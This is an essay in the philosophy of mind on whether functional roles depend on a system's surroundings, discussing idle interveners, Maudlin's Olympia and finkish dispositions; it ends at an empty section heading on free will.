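# Can a system's function be described apart from its environment?

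## Functional roles, counterfactuals and surroundings

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in its system, whatever the system is made of. Philosophers fully developed the view in the last third of the twentieth century, though it has forerunners in Aristotle and Hobbes, and much of cognitive science rests on it. A state's role includes what it would cause in conditions that may never arise. Those effects depend on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself, so a functionalist has to say which surroundings count.

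### Roles and machine tables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with a simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to make someone anxious, lead her to believe there is something the matter with her body, and make her want the state to end. It also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might do all this. In an imaginary Martian, a silicon state might do it, and the Martian would then be in pain too. The two states share a functional role, which is what causes a state and what the state causes together with inputs and other states. A system's functional organisation is the whole pattern of these roles.

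Some everyday kinds are functional in the same way. For example, MIT's course *24.09 Minds and Machines* describes a mousetrap as anything that would respond to a mouse by trapping it, whatever goes on inside. Minds need a richer description, because no single belief has a fixed effect on behaviour. Somebody who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. A functionalist therefore describes inner states by their relations to one another as well as to stimuli and behaviour, most simply with a machine table.

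*What is Functionalism?* (Block 1996) describes a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

| | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input "1" | emits "Odd", goes into S2 | emits "Even", goes into S1 |

*What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) describes a machine by a set of conditionals, one for every pairing of a state with an input. Each has the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it emits output O and goes into state S′". This splits into two conditionals, one about the output and one about the next state, and each cell in the machine's table stands for such a pair. For example, a machine might respond to three 1s in a row with "Odd", "Even", "Odd". Larger tables work the same way.

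What, then, is S1? Block's answer is that there is nothing to S1 beyond its place in the table. A thing is in S1 just in case there are two properties, P and Q, such that

- if the thing has P and receives a 1, it emits "Odd" and comes to have Q;
- if the thing has Q and receives a 1, it emits "Even" and comes to have P; and
- the thing has P.

P could be a position of gears in one machine and a charge in a circuit in another. The label "S1" no longer appears in the definition, and functionalists hope to eliminate mental words from a complete psychological theory in the same way. They would join all the theory's claims into one long sentence, replace every mental word with a variable, and assert that there are states which stand in those relations. Frank Ramsey supplied the logical technique, and David Lewis applied it to the mind. The long sentence would still contain conditionals like those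 in the table, and its truth would depend on what "if" means in them.

### Inputs that never arrive

An AND gate is an electronic component with two inputs and one output, each of which carries a 0 or a 1. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both inputs of a gate carry a 1 for as long as it is in use, so that it only ever outputs 1. In a short blog post, *Frankfurt and functionalism*, Pruss (2007) says that a gate that only ever receives one of its possible input pairs is still an AND gate, because of what it would have done with the others.

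The gate's actual history could not make it an AND gate, because it only ever received the input pair 1, 1 and output 1. Of the sixteen ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four input pairs, eight assign a 1 to that pair. An OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, would have behaved identically in that circuit, and so would a broken component stuck at 1. These devices differ in which counterfactuals are true of them, that is, in what would happen under conditions that may not occur.

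Block gives an example of what goes wrong when we ignore counterfactuals. Someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. We pair the bucket's physical configuration at the first shout with S1, and the heat it gives off or absorbs at that moment with "Odd". We pair its configuration and heat at the second shout with S2 and "Even". Under this pairing, the bucket has run through the parity machine's table, and one could find such a pairing for almost anything. Block replies that a true realisation must satisfy the counterfactuals implicit in the table. It must be true that the bucket would have gone through other states if the input had been different, and a pairing made after the event doesn't show that.

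*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) applies the same requirement to multiplication. A device that yields 9 from 3 and 3 on one occasion is multiplying only if it would also have given the right product for other numbers. The paper also records an objection from the philosopher Colin Klein that computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Klein suggests that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not by altering neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This objection has some force against the idea that experience is a matter of functional organisation. But functionalists can't answer it by dropping the counterfactual requirement, because the bucket would then qualify again.

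### Four ways of stating a role

In *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, Koons and Pruss list four forms that a clause about a role might take. The system may be a whole mind or a part of one, down to a single logic gate.

1. *Indicative conditional.* If the system is in state S and receives input I, then at the next moment it is in state S′ and produces output O.
2. *Subjunctive conditional.* If the system were in S and received I, it would then go into S′ and produce O.
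3. *Disposition.* Whenever the system is in S, it has a disposition to go into S′ and produce O in response to I.
4. *Causal power.* Being in S gives the system the power to produce S′ and O in response to I.

The simplest account of "if" in logic treats the indicative form as a material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) explains that, on this account, "If A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, which makes it equivalent to "either not A, or B". The conditional is therefore true whenever A is false. Suppose someone says "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" and the listener doesn't touch it. Read as a material conditional, the remark is true even if the wire is dead.

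Material conditionals are too weak to single out one functional organisation from the rest, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after the "then". Koons and Pruss apply this to the moon. The moon never receives the inputs that a theory of human psychology mentions, so every clause about what follows on those inputs, read this way, is true of it, and the moon counts as a human-level mind that never thinks about anything. By the same reasoning, the moon satisfies the tables of an AND gate, an OR gate and any other device whose inputs it never receives. Similarly, the gate that only ever receives 1, 1 satisfies whatever outputs a table lists in the three unused rows.

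The moon example counts against only the material reading. Many philosophers think that ordinary indicatives are stronger than material conditionals, so that the truth of the remark about the wire depends on whether the wire was live and whether the listener wore insulation. Koons and Pruss deal separately with these stronger readings, which they group with the subjunctive conditional. Subjunctives have to be stronger than material conditionals in any case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, W. V. Quine observed in 1950 that every counterfactual with a false "if" part would be true if analysed as a material conditional.

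Material conditionals are too weak even if we also require that the system actually pass through the states in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from a temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0" and the other two temperatures as "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like a device that flips its own output at every step. All the material conditionals are true of that morning. The subjunctive ones are false, because whether a rock at T goes on to T+1 depends on the time of day and other outside factors. Subjunctive conditionals therefore correctly rule out the rock as an implementation of the device, but they do so because of the position of the sun, which is not part of the rock. The stronger conditionals that functionalists need thus depend on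 the system's surroundings.

Dispositions and powers look more promising here. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger, as a wine glass tends to break when it hits the floor. One can say that the rock has no disposition of its own to go from T to T+1, because the sun does the warming. How much this helps depends on what a disposition is. For Gilbert Ryle, a thing has a disposition just when the matching subjunctive conditional is true of it, and in that case the dispositional form only restates the subjunctive form. Other philosophers distinguish the two, not least because outside interference can make the conditional false while the disposition seems to remain. Koons and Pruss favour Aristotelian causal powers, which are intrinsic properties that a thing's nature gives it.

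### The gate, its power supply and its surroundings

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself. The usual example is mass, as opposed to weight, which varies with the pull of whatever planet is nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes David Lewis's test, which is that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but will differ in their extrinsic properties if their surroundings differ.

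Whether a counterfactual is true can depend on a system's surroundings. Suppose nobody ever strikes a particular match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only because the room contains oxygen, the match is dry and there is little wind. Adding "in a room without oxygen" to the "if" part makes the statement false. In 1947 Nelson Goodman raised the general problem of which background facts a counterfactual takes for granted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains it. A counterfactual cannot take all the actual facts for granted, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match, but identifying those facts requires further counterfactuals, so the account is circular.

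Most theorists now appeal to context to decide which counterfactuals are true. In an example of Quine's, people discussing Caesar's brutality can truly say that he would have used the atom bomb had he been in command in the Korean War, while people discussing his choice of weapons can truly say that he would have used catapults. This may well be right about how people speak, but it would be awkward for a functionalist to rely on, because whether someone is in pain does not seem to depend on what other people have in mind when they discuss her.

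The gate needs electric power as the match needs oxygen. It would output 0 for the pair 0, 1 if the power were on, but without power it would process nothing. The power supply is outside the gate, but it is not an input like the signals on the two lines, because it appears in no row of the gate's table. It is one of the support conditions, the outside conditions a system needs to work at all. The vending machine in the MIT course is in one of six combinations of states at any time, depending on the drinks it has left and the coins it has received, "or else it's shut down". The course puts the support conditions in that last remark, beside the table.

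The environment is everything outside the boundary drawn around the system. For the gate, it includes the sources of the two signals, the power supply, and idle surroundings, which are things that currently make no difference to the gate, such as the workbench and a technician at the next desk. The boundary is partly a matter of choice, since an engineer who builds a battery into the casing turns a support condition into part of the system. Surroundings that are idle now may also matter in other circumstances. A technician who would cut the power on seeing a 0 affects what the gate would do, even if he sits there for years without acting.

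A working gate could have a perfect duplicate in a drawer. "It would output 1 if it received two 1s" is true of the working gate but false of the duplicate, assuming that signals could reach the drawer but power could not. So this counterfactual does not state an intrinsic property. "It would output 1 if it received two 1s and had its normal power supply" might be true of both. A functionalist could hope to keep moving outside conditions into the "if" part until what remains is true of the system in itself. But Goodman's list of conditions for the match had no obvious end, and "normal" needs explaining.

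The question is whether the facts about a system's function follow from the system alone, from the system and its actual surroundings, or from the system and some privileged surroundings. If functional organisation determines who has a mind, the answer helps determine which animals and machines have one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) already discusses functionalism as part of a framework for assessing consciousness in AI. The answer also bears on who has moral status, a claim to consideration for one's own sake, since many people hold that a being has this status because it can feel or think.

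Two recent papers defend describing a system's function by appeal to the system alone. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, and according to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), its own thermal and mechanical structure fixes how it bends. A related paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), excludes disconnected backup machinery and physically idle devices from a system's present causal structure, regardless of what an observer might say these parts would have done in a different arrangement. This treats duplicate systems alike, as it should if having a mind is intrinsic. Defenders still need a way to state the strip's response without tacitly assuming suitable surroundings.

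Evaluating the subjunctive conditional in the gate's actual surroundings is the most literal reading, but it makes the gate's function depend on the technician's intentions. Wide functionalists accept that some roles involve things beyond the body, but letting a bystander who does nothing alter those roles goes further. The remaining option is to evaluate the counterfactuals relative to privileged surroundings, or an appropriate environment. An engineer can look up the right voltage for the gate in a data sheet. The brain has no data sheet, so teleofunctionalists, who define roles by what a state is supposed to do, usually look to its history instead. Pruss argues that none of these approaches will work for a functionalist who wants to do without purpose, and he begins with the bystander who never acts.

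## The argument from an intervener who never acts

Pruss borrowed his bystander from a debate about free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a case about two men, Jones and Black. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in and make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

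Frankfurt was arguing against the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there, since Black played no part in what Jones did. Frankfurt concluded that the principle is false.

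Some philosophers reject this conclusion about responsibility, but Pruss needs only the structure of the case. Black, an idle intervener, would change what Jones does if a certain condition arose, but it does not arise, so he never acts. His presence changes what Jones would have done if the condition had arisen, without changing Jones himself. Pruss concludes more generally that we should not use counterfactuals, or facts about what the laws of nature would let a thing do, to describe what the thing is like in itself.

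### Pruss's premises

Applied to functionalism, the lesson gives the following argument.

1. A functional description of a system depends on counterfactuals about the system.
2. Having a functioning mind is an intrinsic property of whatever has one.
3. An idle intervener can change the counterfactuals about a system without causally affecting it, and so without changing its intrinsic properties.
4. Therefore, whether a system has a functioning mind is not a matter of its functional description.

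Suppose that having a mind consists in satisfying some functional description, and take a person who satisfies it. By premise 1, the description includes counterfactuals. By premise 3, an idle intervener could make enough of them false that she no longer satisfied the description, in which case she would have no mind. But her intrinsic properties would be unchanged, so by premise 2 she would still have one. The argument doesn't require such an intervener ever to have existed, because functionalism is a theory of what it is to have a mind and so must hold for merely possible cases as well.

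An intervener has to watch the system, and watching is a causal process, but the causation runs only from the system to him. He sees light that would have bounced off the system anyway, and he sends nothing back. His need to watch therefore doesn't make premise 3 too strong. Premise 2 is more controversial, because what a person's thoughts are about may depend on her surroundings.

### The watched gate

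Pruss illustrates premise 3 with a logic gate. Suppose that an AND gate receives a 1 on its first line and a 0 on its second for as long as it is in use, and therefore outputs 0. A watcher beside it would force it to output 0 if he saw any other pair of inputs, but he never sees one, so he never acts. The table shows what the gate would do with and without him, and adds a second watcher who would instead force it to output 1 if both inputs were 0.

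| Inputs | Nobody watching | Watcher who would force a 0 | Watcher who would force a 1 on 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (actual) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first watcher changes only one entry, because the gate would have output 0 for inputs 0, 1 and 0, 0 anyway, but that change turns the AND gate's table into that of a component stuck at 0. The second watcher turns it into the table of a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs match. Since only the top row ever occurs, a watcher with a suitable plan could give the gate any of the eight tables that have a 0 in that row. Pruss's claim that we can alter a system's counterfactual properties in almost any way we like is therefore hardly an exaggeration.

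How the watcher would force the output matters a little. If he would clamp the output wire, an engineer could say that the gate would still have produced a 1 and the clamp would have overridden it. The example works better if he would reach inside the casing and hold the last transistor, because then there would be no 1 to override.

Pruss concludes that the watched gate is not an AND gate. Many engineers would probably say that it is a perfectly good AND gate with a watcher next to it, much as one wants to say that a watched person still has a mind. If they are right, simple counterfactuals misdescribe gates as well as minds, and the error is in premise 1. A functionalist who agrees with them needs another account of what makes the component an AND gate. The usual candidate is a disposition that the watcher would stop the gate from displaying but would not remove. The argument still counts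 against any functionalism that relies on the simple counterfactuals.

The same argument applies to a whole mind. Imagine a mind made of gates, each with its own watcher, and suppose no watcher acts for an hour. Every gate does what it would have done unwatched, so the mind goes through the same states in the same order. By the counterfactual test, though, the mind is a collection of components stuck at 0 or 1 during that hour.

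### The bomb and the script

Koons and Pruss later gave versions of the argument that concern a person directly. In one, a woman wears a bomb that will explode if a certain system in her brain is in state S and receives input I. The bomb never explodes. A psychological theory might include the clause that if the system were in S and received I, it would go into state S′. That clause is false of her, because she would be dead. It is also false as a claim about probability, since S′ is very unlikely given S and I. Koons and Pruss observe that wearing such a bomb doesn't stop anyone from having a mind.

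This version does not need premise 2. It relies on the judgement that an unexploded bomb cannot take away a mind. Someone could accept this judgement and still hold that many mental states depend on the surroundings in other ways, so a functionalist can't answer the argument simply by denying that minds are intrinsic.

An obvious repair is to add a condition to each clause, so that it reads "if the system were in S, received I *and survived until the next moment*, it would go into S′". This solves the problem of the bomb, because whenever the woman receives I in state S and survives, the bomb has failed to go off and her brain goes into S′ as usual.

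Koons and Pruss reply with an intervener who would not destroy anything. A neural manipulator has a script of the states a subject is to pass through. If she showed signs of departing from it, he would intervene in her brain to keep her on it, and if she somehow departed for one step, he would return her to it immediately. She follows the script of her own accord, so he never intervenes.

The parity machine shows how this affects a functional description. The machine starts in S1 and receives a series of 1s. The script lists what the machine would do anyway: emit "Odd" and go into S2, then emit "Even" and go into S1, and so on. The machine's table contains two claims about the first step.

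- If the machine is in S1 and receives a 1, it emits "Odd" and goes into S2. This is true, because it is what happens.
- If the machine is in S2 and receives a 1, it emits "Even" and goes into S1. This is now false. Had the machine been in S2, the manipulator would have put it back on the script, so it would have emitted "Odd" and ended up in S2.

At the second step, the first claim is false and the second is true. At each step, only the claim that describes what the machine is doing at that moment holds. Block's definition of S1 requires both claims to hold together, so the machine is never in S1, although its gears turn exactly as they would have without the manipulator. The survival condition makes no difference here, because the machine survives in every case.

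Koons and Pruss say that the manipulator falsifies all the usual conditionals. This is slightly too strong, since those whose "if" part comes true when expected remain true. But a psychology rich enough to describe a human being would contain an enormous number of clauses, and very few of them apply to what a person is doing at any moment. Koons and Pruss add that ruling out outside interference would not help much, because a disorder inside the brain could have the same effect.

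### Shiller's bystander

Derek Shiller, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, gives a version of the argument that relies on chance. His paper "Bomb Threats for Functionalists" is forthcoming in *Erkenntnis*. In the abstract, on PhilPeople, he observes that functionalists attribute consciousness to systems that show certain patterns of behaviour and state changes. He challenges them to explain why some influences disrupt these patterns without, intuitively, removing consciousness.

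Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, treats functional organisation as a set of claims much like those in a machine table. He allows some of these claims to give probabilities instead of certainties, and the bomb makes those probabilities wrong.

The blog post *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* describes an ordinary person standing next to a bomb that has a high chance of going off in every millisecond, which would vaporise her whole brain. By luck, it never goes off. If the chance is nine in ten per millisecond, the chance that she is still there ten milliseconds later is one in ten billion, so her brain is very unlikely to go into any of the states that a psychological theory predicts. Koons and Pruss's bomb affected only what would follow a combination of state and input that never occurred, whereas Shiller's makes even the transitions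 that do occur extremely improbable.

Shiller also specifies that tiny vibrations in the air can set the bomb off. If the intervener had even raised a hand, the air would have moved differently. We therefore can't reply that the bomb would have stayed quiet whatever she did, just because it stayed quiet when she did nothing.

According to the blog post, Shiller considers several ways a functionalist could discount the bomb. Discounting all outside forces fails because a conscious brain needs some of them, such as pressure. Discounting abnormal forces ties consciousness to whatever makes conditions normal, which may involve distant populations or the evolutionary past. Discounting destructive forces works for the bomb but fails for a device that would disrupt experience without destroying anything. For example, a machine might be very likely to send magnetic pulses into someone's visual cortex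 and disrupt her visual experience, but stay off by luck. The survival condition failed against the manipulator for the same reason.

Another option is to hold fixed the forces that actually act on the system. The bomb exerts none, so we would leave it out. But some systems work only because the forces on them vary. A floor pushes back harder on someone who presses down harder, so if we held its actual push fixed, we would wrongly predict what would happen if she jumped. Shiller objects that on this proposal, systems that depend on such variation would generally not be conscious, however much they otherwise resembled a conscious system. He also considers the reply that the bomb leaves the bystander's dispositions in place, but doubts that there is always a fact about which dispositions a person has.

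A reader commenting under the blog post suggests looking at shorter and shorter intervals, which works up to a point. If the bomb goes off at a constant rate *r*, the chance that it does not explode within a time *t* is e^(−*rt*), which approaches 1 as *t* approaches 0. A nine-in-ten chance of exploding within a millisecond gives a rate of about 2.3 per millisecond, and the chance of an explosion within any given microsecond is then only about 0.2 per cent. A bomb with a higher rate could make an explosion likely over any fixed interval, but for any given rate the chance still approaches 0 as the interval shrinks. So one could describe the brain by its rates of change at an instant, with separate terms for the ordinary changes and the risk of explosion.

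This is a neat answer to the bomb, but pains and beliefs play their roles over seconds or years. To get from instantaneous rates to those roles, a functionalist would have to add up the ordinary changes and justify leaving out the explosion. The answer also doesn't address the scripted manipulator, who would respond with certainty and as fast as we like.

### Counting only what actually happens

The blog post favours the reply that functionalists can stop relying on what would have happened. On this view, consciousness depends on which of a system's states actually cause which others. The bomb causes nothing in the bystander's brain, so it is irrelevant. The same goes for the watcher and the manipulator. This reply rejects Pruss's premise 1, at least for consciousness.

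The post also draws on ordinary life to argue that the bystander is conscious. People drive in traffic, play sports and fight in wars, where their surroundings constantly change what their brains are likely to do next. They report afterwards that they were conscious, and we believe them. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because an idle threat changes nothing in the brain, including the processes that form memories and produce reports. People would therefore say the same things afterwards whether or not the threat had removed their consciousness. Their reports support the post's conclusion only if we already trust them in such cases, which admittedly most of us do.

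Shiller expects such a reply and thinks it gives up too much. Functionalists need the counterfactual requirement to avoid finding programs everywhere, as with Block's bucket. Each physical state of the bucket also helps cause the next, so requiring only a chain of causally linked states would not rule it out. The post answers that a wall and a laptop running a word processor differ in plenty of actual causal ways, and that a theory of consciousness can appeal to those differences. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open which differences matter.

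The counterfactual requirement is also an incomplete safeguard. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes, Hilary Putnam argued that one can map even a full set of counterfactuals onto a physical system if one can define its states arbitrarily, for instance by treating unrelated conditions as one state. Both sides therefore need some restriction on what counts as a real state of the system, and that restriction may rule out the bucket without much help from counterfactuals.

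Somebody who counts only the actual causes of the output can say that the watcher makes no difference to the gate, but she can no longer say that it is an AND gate. When an AND gate receives 1, 0, the 0 on the second line causes the output of 0, and the 1 on the first line contributes nothing. If the gate is replaced with a wire that copies the second line, the output is still 0 and the second line still causes it. The two devices differ in what they would do with 0, 1, where the gate would output 0 and the wire 1.

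This need not be a problem for a theory on which consciousness is a kind of causal activity. But it is a serious problem for computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious because it runs a certain sort of program, since a program specifies responses to inputs that may never arrive. The blog post therefore counts the bomb as evidence against computational functionalism and, for people who think conscious AI depends on that view, against conscious AI.

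### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already argued that machinery that does nothing cannot matter to consciousness. He claims that a computational theory of consciousness is committed to the first two of these statements, and that they conflict with the third.

- *Sufficiency.* Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has a certain experience, say a toothache, while it does so.
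- *Necessity.* A system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience.* Two systems that go through the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork computer that runs the toothache program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step Klara reads a trough, fills or empties it if necessary, and moves to another. For any one run, we can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara would visit them. Where Klara would return to a trough, he adds a second one and joins the two with a pipe, so they fill and empty together.

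A much simpler machine can now make the same changes. An arm travels once along the row, filling some troughs with a hose and knocking open the drains of others. It would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so at best it computes a constant function, like the gate stuck at 0. It follows from the necessity condition that the arm has no toothache.

To supply the missing counterfactuals, Maudlin puts a float in each trough, with a latch the arm releases as it passes. He then adds a copy of Klara for every step, frozen in the state Klara would have reached by a block of wood between its gears. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull a chain, freeing the copy to take over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs the program. In the actual run, every trough holds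 the expected amount, the chains hang slack, and no copy moves.

| Machine | What moves during the run | Does it run the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Klara | Klara's clockwork | Yes |
| Arm, latches and floats, without the copies | Arm and latches | No |
| Olympia | Arm and latches | Yes |
| Olympia with second blocks | Arm and latches | No |

The sufficiency condition implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the necessity condition implies that the arm and latches without the copies do not. But exactly the same activity takes place in both, so by the supervenience thesis either both have a toothache or neither does.

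The second blocks in the last row are thin pieces of metal that hang between the gear teeth of each copy and touch nothing. If the wooden block came out, the gears would jam on the metal. Each piece is an idle intervener, and it does to Olympia what the watcher does to the gate. Maudlin gets the same result by letting the chains rust. Once they are so weak that a pull would break them, Olympia no longer runs the program, although nothing new happens in any run.

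Pruss's premise 2 would not be enough for this argument. The metal hangs inside Olympia, so adding it changes Olympia's intrinsic properties, and a functionalist could say that this is why the toothache stops. Maudlin needs the stronger claim that only activity counts. He supports it with the example of a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although it would no longer bounce off those pins if we launched it differently. He also imagines two recordings of a brain in which every neuron fires identically, but between the recordings someone has cut a connection that played no part in either episode. On the computational theory, the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second, which no brain researcher would infer from the recordings. A computationalist can accept this result, but it is hard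 to believe.

Maudlin's argument therefore supports the actual-causation reply. He says that functionalists who look to the causal structure behind a piece of behaviour will ignore the frozen copies, and he finds their verdict far more plausible than the computationalist's. But his argument also confirms that the reply must give up the claim that running the right program guarantees the experience. Klara and Olympia run the same program on the same data, yet if only actual causes count, Olympia has no more of a toothache than the arm does, while Klara may well have one. A computationalist cannot easily retreat to claims about intelligence or understanding, which depend on dispositions more obviously than a toothache does. Maudlin points out that Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently with the second blocks out of the way and stupidly with them in place, though the process would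 be exactly the same.

He suggests that having the right program, counterfactuals included, may still be necessary for consciousness, as long as the system's physical activity directly supports those counterfactuals. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* develops this kind of answer using the example of a register, a small store that a machine reads and writes at every step. We work out what the machine would do if the register held a different value by imagining it set to that value and following the consequences. The register this counterfactual depends on also helps produce the machine's present state, whereas Olympia's frozen copies produce nothing, so the counterfactuals that depend on them do not count.

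This keeps counterfactuals in the theory and makes the second blocks irrelevant, but it does not yet deal with an intervener who would act on the register itself. If the register were set to another value while the scripted manipulator was standing by, he would change it straight back, and the usual consequences would not follow. To get the usual answer, we have to imagine the situation without him, even though he is actually there.

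## Dispositions that interference hides or removes

Functionalists may have a principled reason to leave the manipulator out. A wine glass packed in foam would survive a fall, but it is still fragile, or disposed to break. Functionalists can likewise say that the watched gate is still disposed to output 1 when it receives two 1s, even though it would not do so. This reply requires an account of dispositions on which having one is not just a matter of what would happen in the relevant conditions.

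### Finks and masks

Ryle equated having a disposition with the truth of the matching conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Goodman and Quine also held this simple conditional analysis.

C. B. Martin's 1994 counterexamples concern an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin connects a dead wire to a device, the electro-fink, that would sense an approaching conductor and make the wire live. The dead wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, although it has no disposition to. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead when a conductor approaches. The wire then has the disposition, but the conditional "if a conductor touched it, it would conduct" is false. A fink is anything that would remove a disposition, or supply a missing one, when the disposition's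 trigger occurred.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers an objection about timing. If the fink is slow, the wire will conduct before the fink acts. If it acts instantly, the example involves a strange kind of causation, and we shouldn't trust our judgements about it. Lewis answers that many responses take time, such as a current that is strong enough and lasts long enough to electrocute someone. For that response, a fast circuit breaker is a reverse-cycle electro-fink, because it makes the wire dead after the touch but before the current has lasted long enough to electrocute anyone.

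A mask, or antidote, blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. *Teleological Dispositions* presents Alexander Bird's example of a poison that is already killing someone who could still take the antidote. The poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, but it would not kill him if he took the antidote. Bird also describes a pile of uranium large enough for a runaway chain reaction, with boron rods that would drop in and absorb the radiation as soon as it rose. The uranium keeps its disposition to undergo such a reaction, but the rods prevent it.

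Koons and Pruss's bomb is a fink because it would destroy the structures that would otherwise take the woman's brain into S′. Pruss's watcher is a fink if he would rewire the gate, and a mask if he would only hold part of it still.

Some philosophers deny that the disposition survives in these cases. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, also thinks the simple analysis survives Martin's examples, though he gives other counterexamples to it. On this view, the watched gate has lost its disposition to output 1 for two 1s and has only the disposition to do so when nobody interferes.

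Lewis answers with a story about a sorcerer who takes a liking to a fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but if anyone struck it, he would instantly cast a spell to stop it from breaking. Other glasses from the same production line are exact duplicates of his, and they are certainly fragile. If duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, his glass is fragile too. Lewis finds both this principle and the simple analysis attractive, but he prefers the principle. The principle resembles Pruss's own premise that having a mind is intrinsic, so Pruss can't easily object to it.

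### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis still uses a conditional, but he applies it to the causal basis of a disposition, which is the property that joins with the trigger to cause the response. For a glass, this might be its molecular structure. On his analysis, a thing is disposed at a time *t* to give response *r* to trigger *s* just in case there are a property B and a later time *t*′ such that

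1. the thing has B at *t*, and B is intrinsic to it;
2. if the thing received *s* at *t* and kept B until *t*′, then *s* and B would together cause it to give *r*; and
3. that cause would be complete as far as the thing's intrinsic properties are concerned, though it might leave out conditions elsewhere.

The first clause requires an intrinsic basis because of cases like Willie's. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother is neither, so people who bother Willie get hurt. Lewis attributes the disposition to hurt them to the brother, because its basis is in the brother.

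The second clause deals with finks. We suppose that someone strikes the sorcerer's glass and that the glass keeps its structure, though it would not. This is more far-fetched than supposing the strike alone, but under that supposition the glass would break. B must also help cause the response. Otherwise the colour of Martin's dead wire would count as a basis, because the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it and the wire stayed the same colour.

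The third clause covers a thing that has only part of the basis for a disposition and would gain the rest when the trigger occurred. For example, a glass that has only part of the basis for fragility is not yet fragile.

For the watched gate, let B be the gate's wiring, meaning its transistors and the connections between them. Suppose the watcher would cut one of the connections if he saw two 1s. If the gate received two 1s and kept its wiring until the output settled, it would output 1 because of the inputs and the wiring. It would also output 0 for each of the other three pairs. The gate has all four dispositions of an AND gate, so it counts as one. For the same reason, a system keeps its dispositions despite the bomb or the scripted manipulator, provided that the manipulator would work by changing the system's state before that state had its usual effects.

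But the watcher might instead keep the last transistor from switching. The gate would then output 0 even though its wiring hadn't changed, so on Lewis's analysis it is not disposed to output 1.

| Component and bystander | Would it output 1 for 1, 1? | Is it disposed to, on Lewis's analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Working gate; watcher would cut a connection | No | Yes |
| Working gate; watcher would hold the last transistor | No | No |
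| Gate with a missing connection; technician would restore it in time | Yes | No |

The middle row looks wrong, since the choice between cutting and holding shouldn't decide whether an untouched component is an AND gate. Holding the gate's whole intrinsic character fixed would not help. Lewis points out that a glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same could not bend or vibrate, and so could not break. Similarly, a gate whose internal state stayed the same could never switch from 0 to 1.

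Lewis deals with antidotes by making the trigger more specific. A poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*. He suspects that this differs only in wording from saying that the antidote masks the poison's disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension between this approach and Lewis's argument about the sorcerer, which relied on duplicates having the same dispositions. If we deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, it has different dispositions from an unpacked duplicate.

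Exceptions matter to a functionalist because every clause of a psychological theory would need a list of them, and the list of possible masks, like Goodman's list of conditions for the match, has no obvious end. A functionalist could instead write "unless something interferes", but Handfield concedes in *Unfinkable dispositions*, about a similar proposal, that we have little understanding of finks and antidotes except as things that make the conditional false. The obvious way to give "interferes" more content is to say that interference comes from outside the system.

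### The parallel with free will

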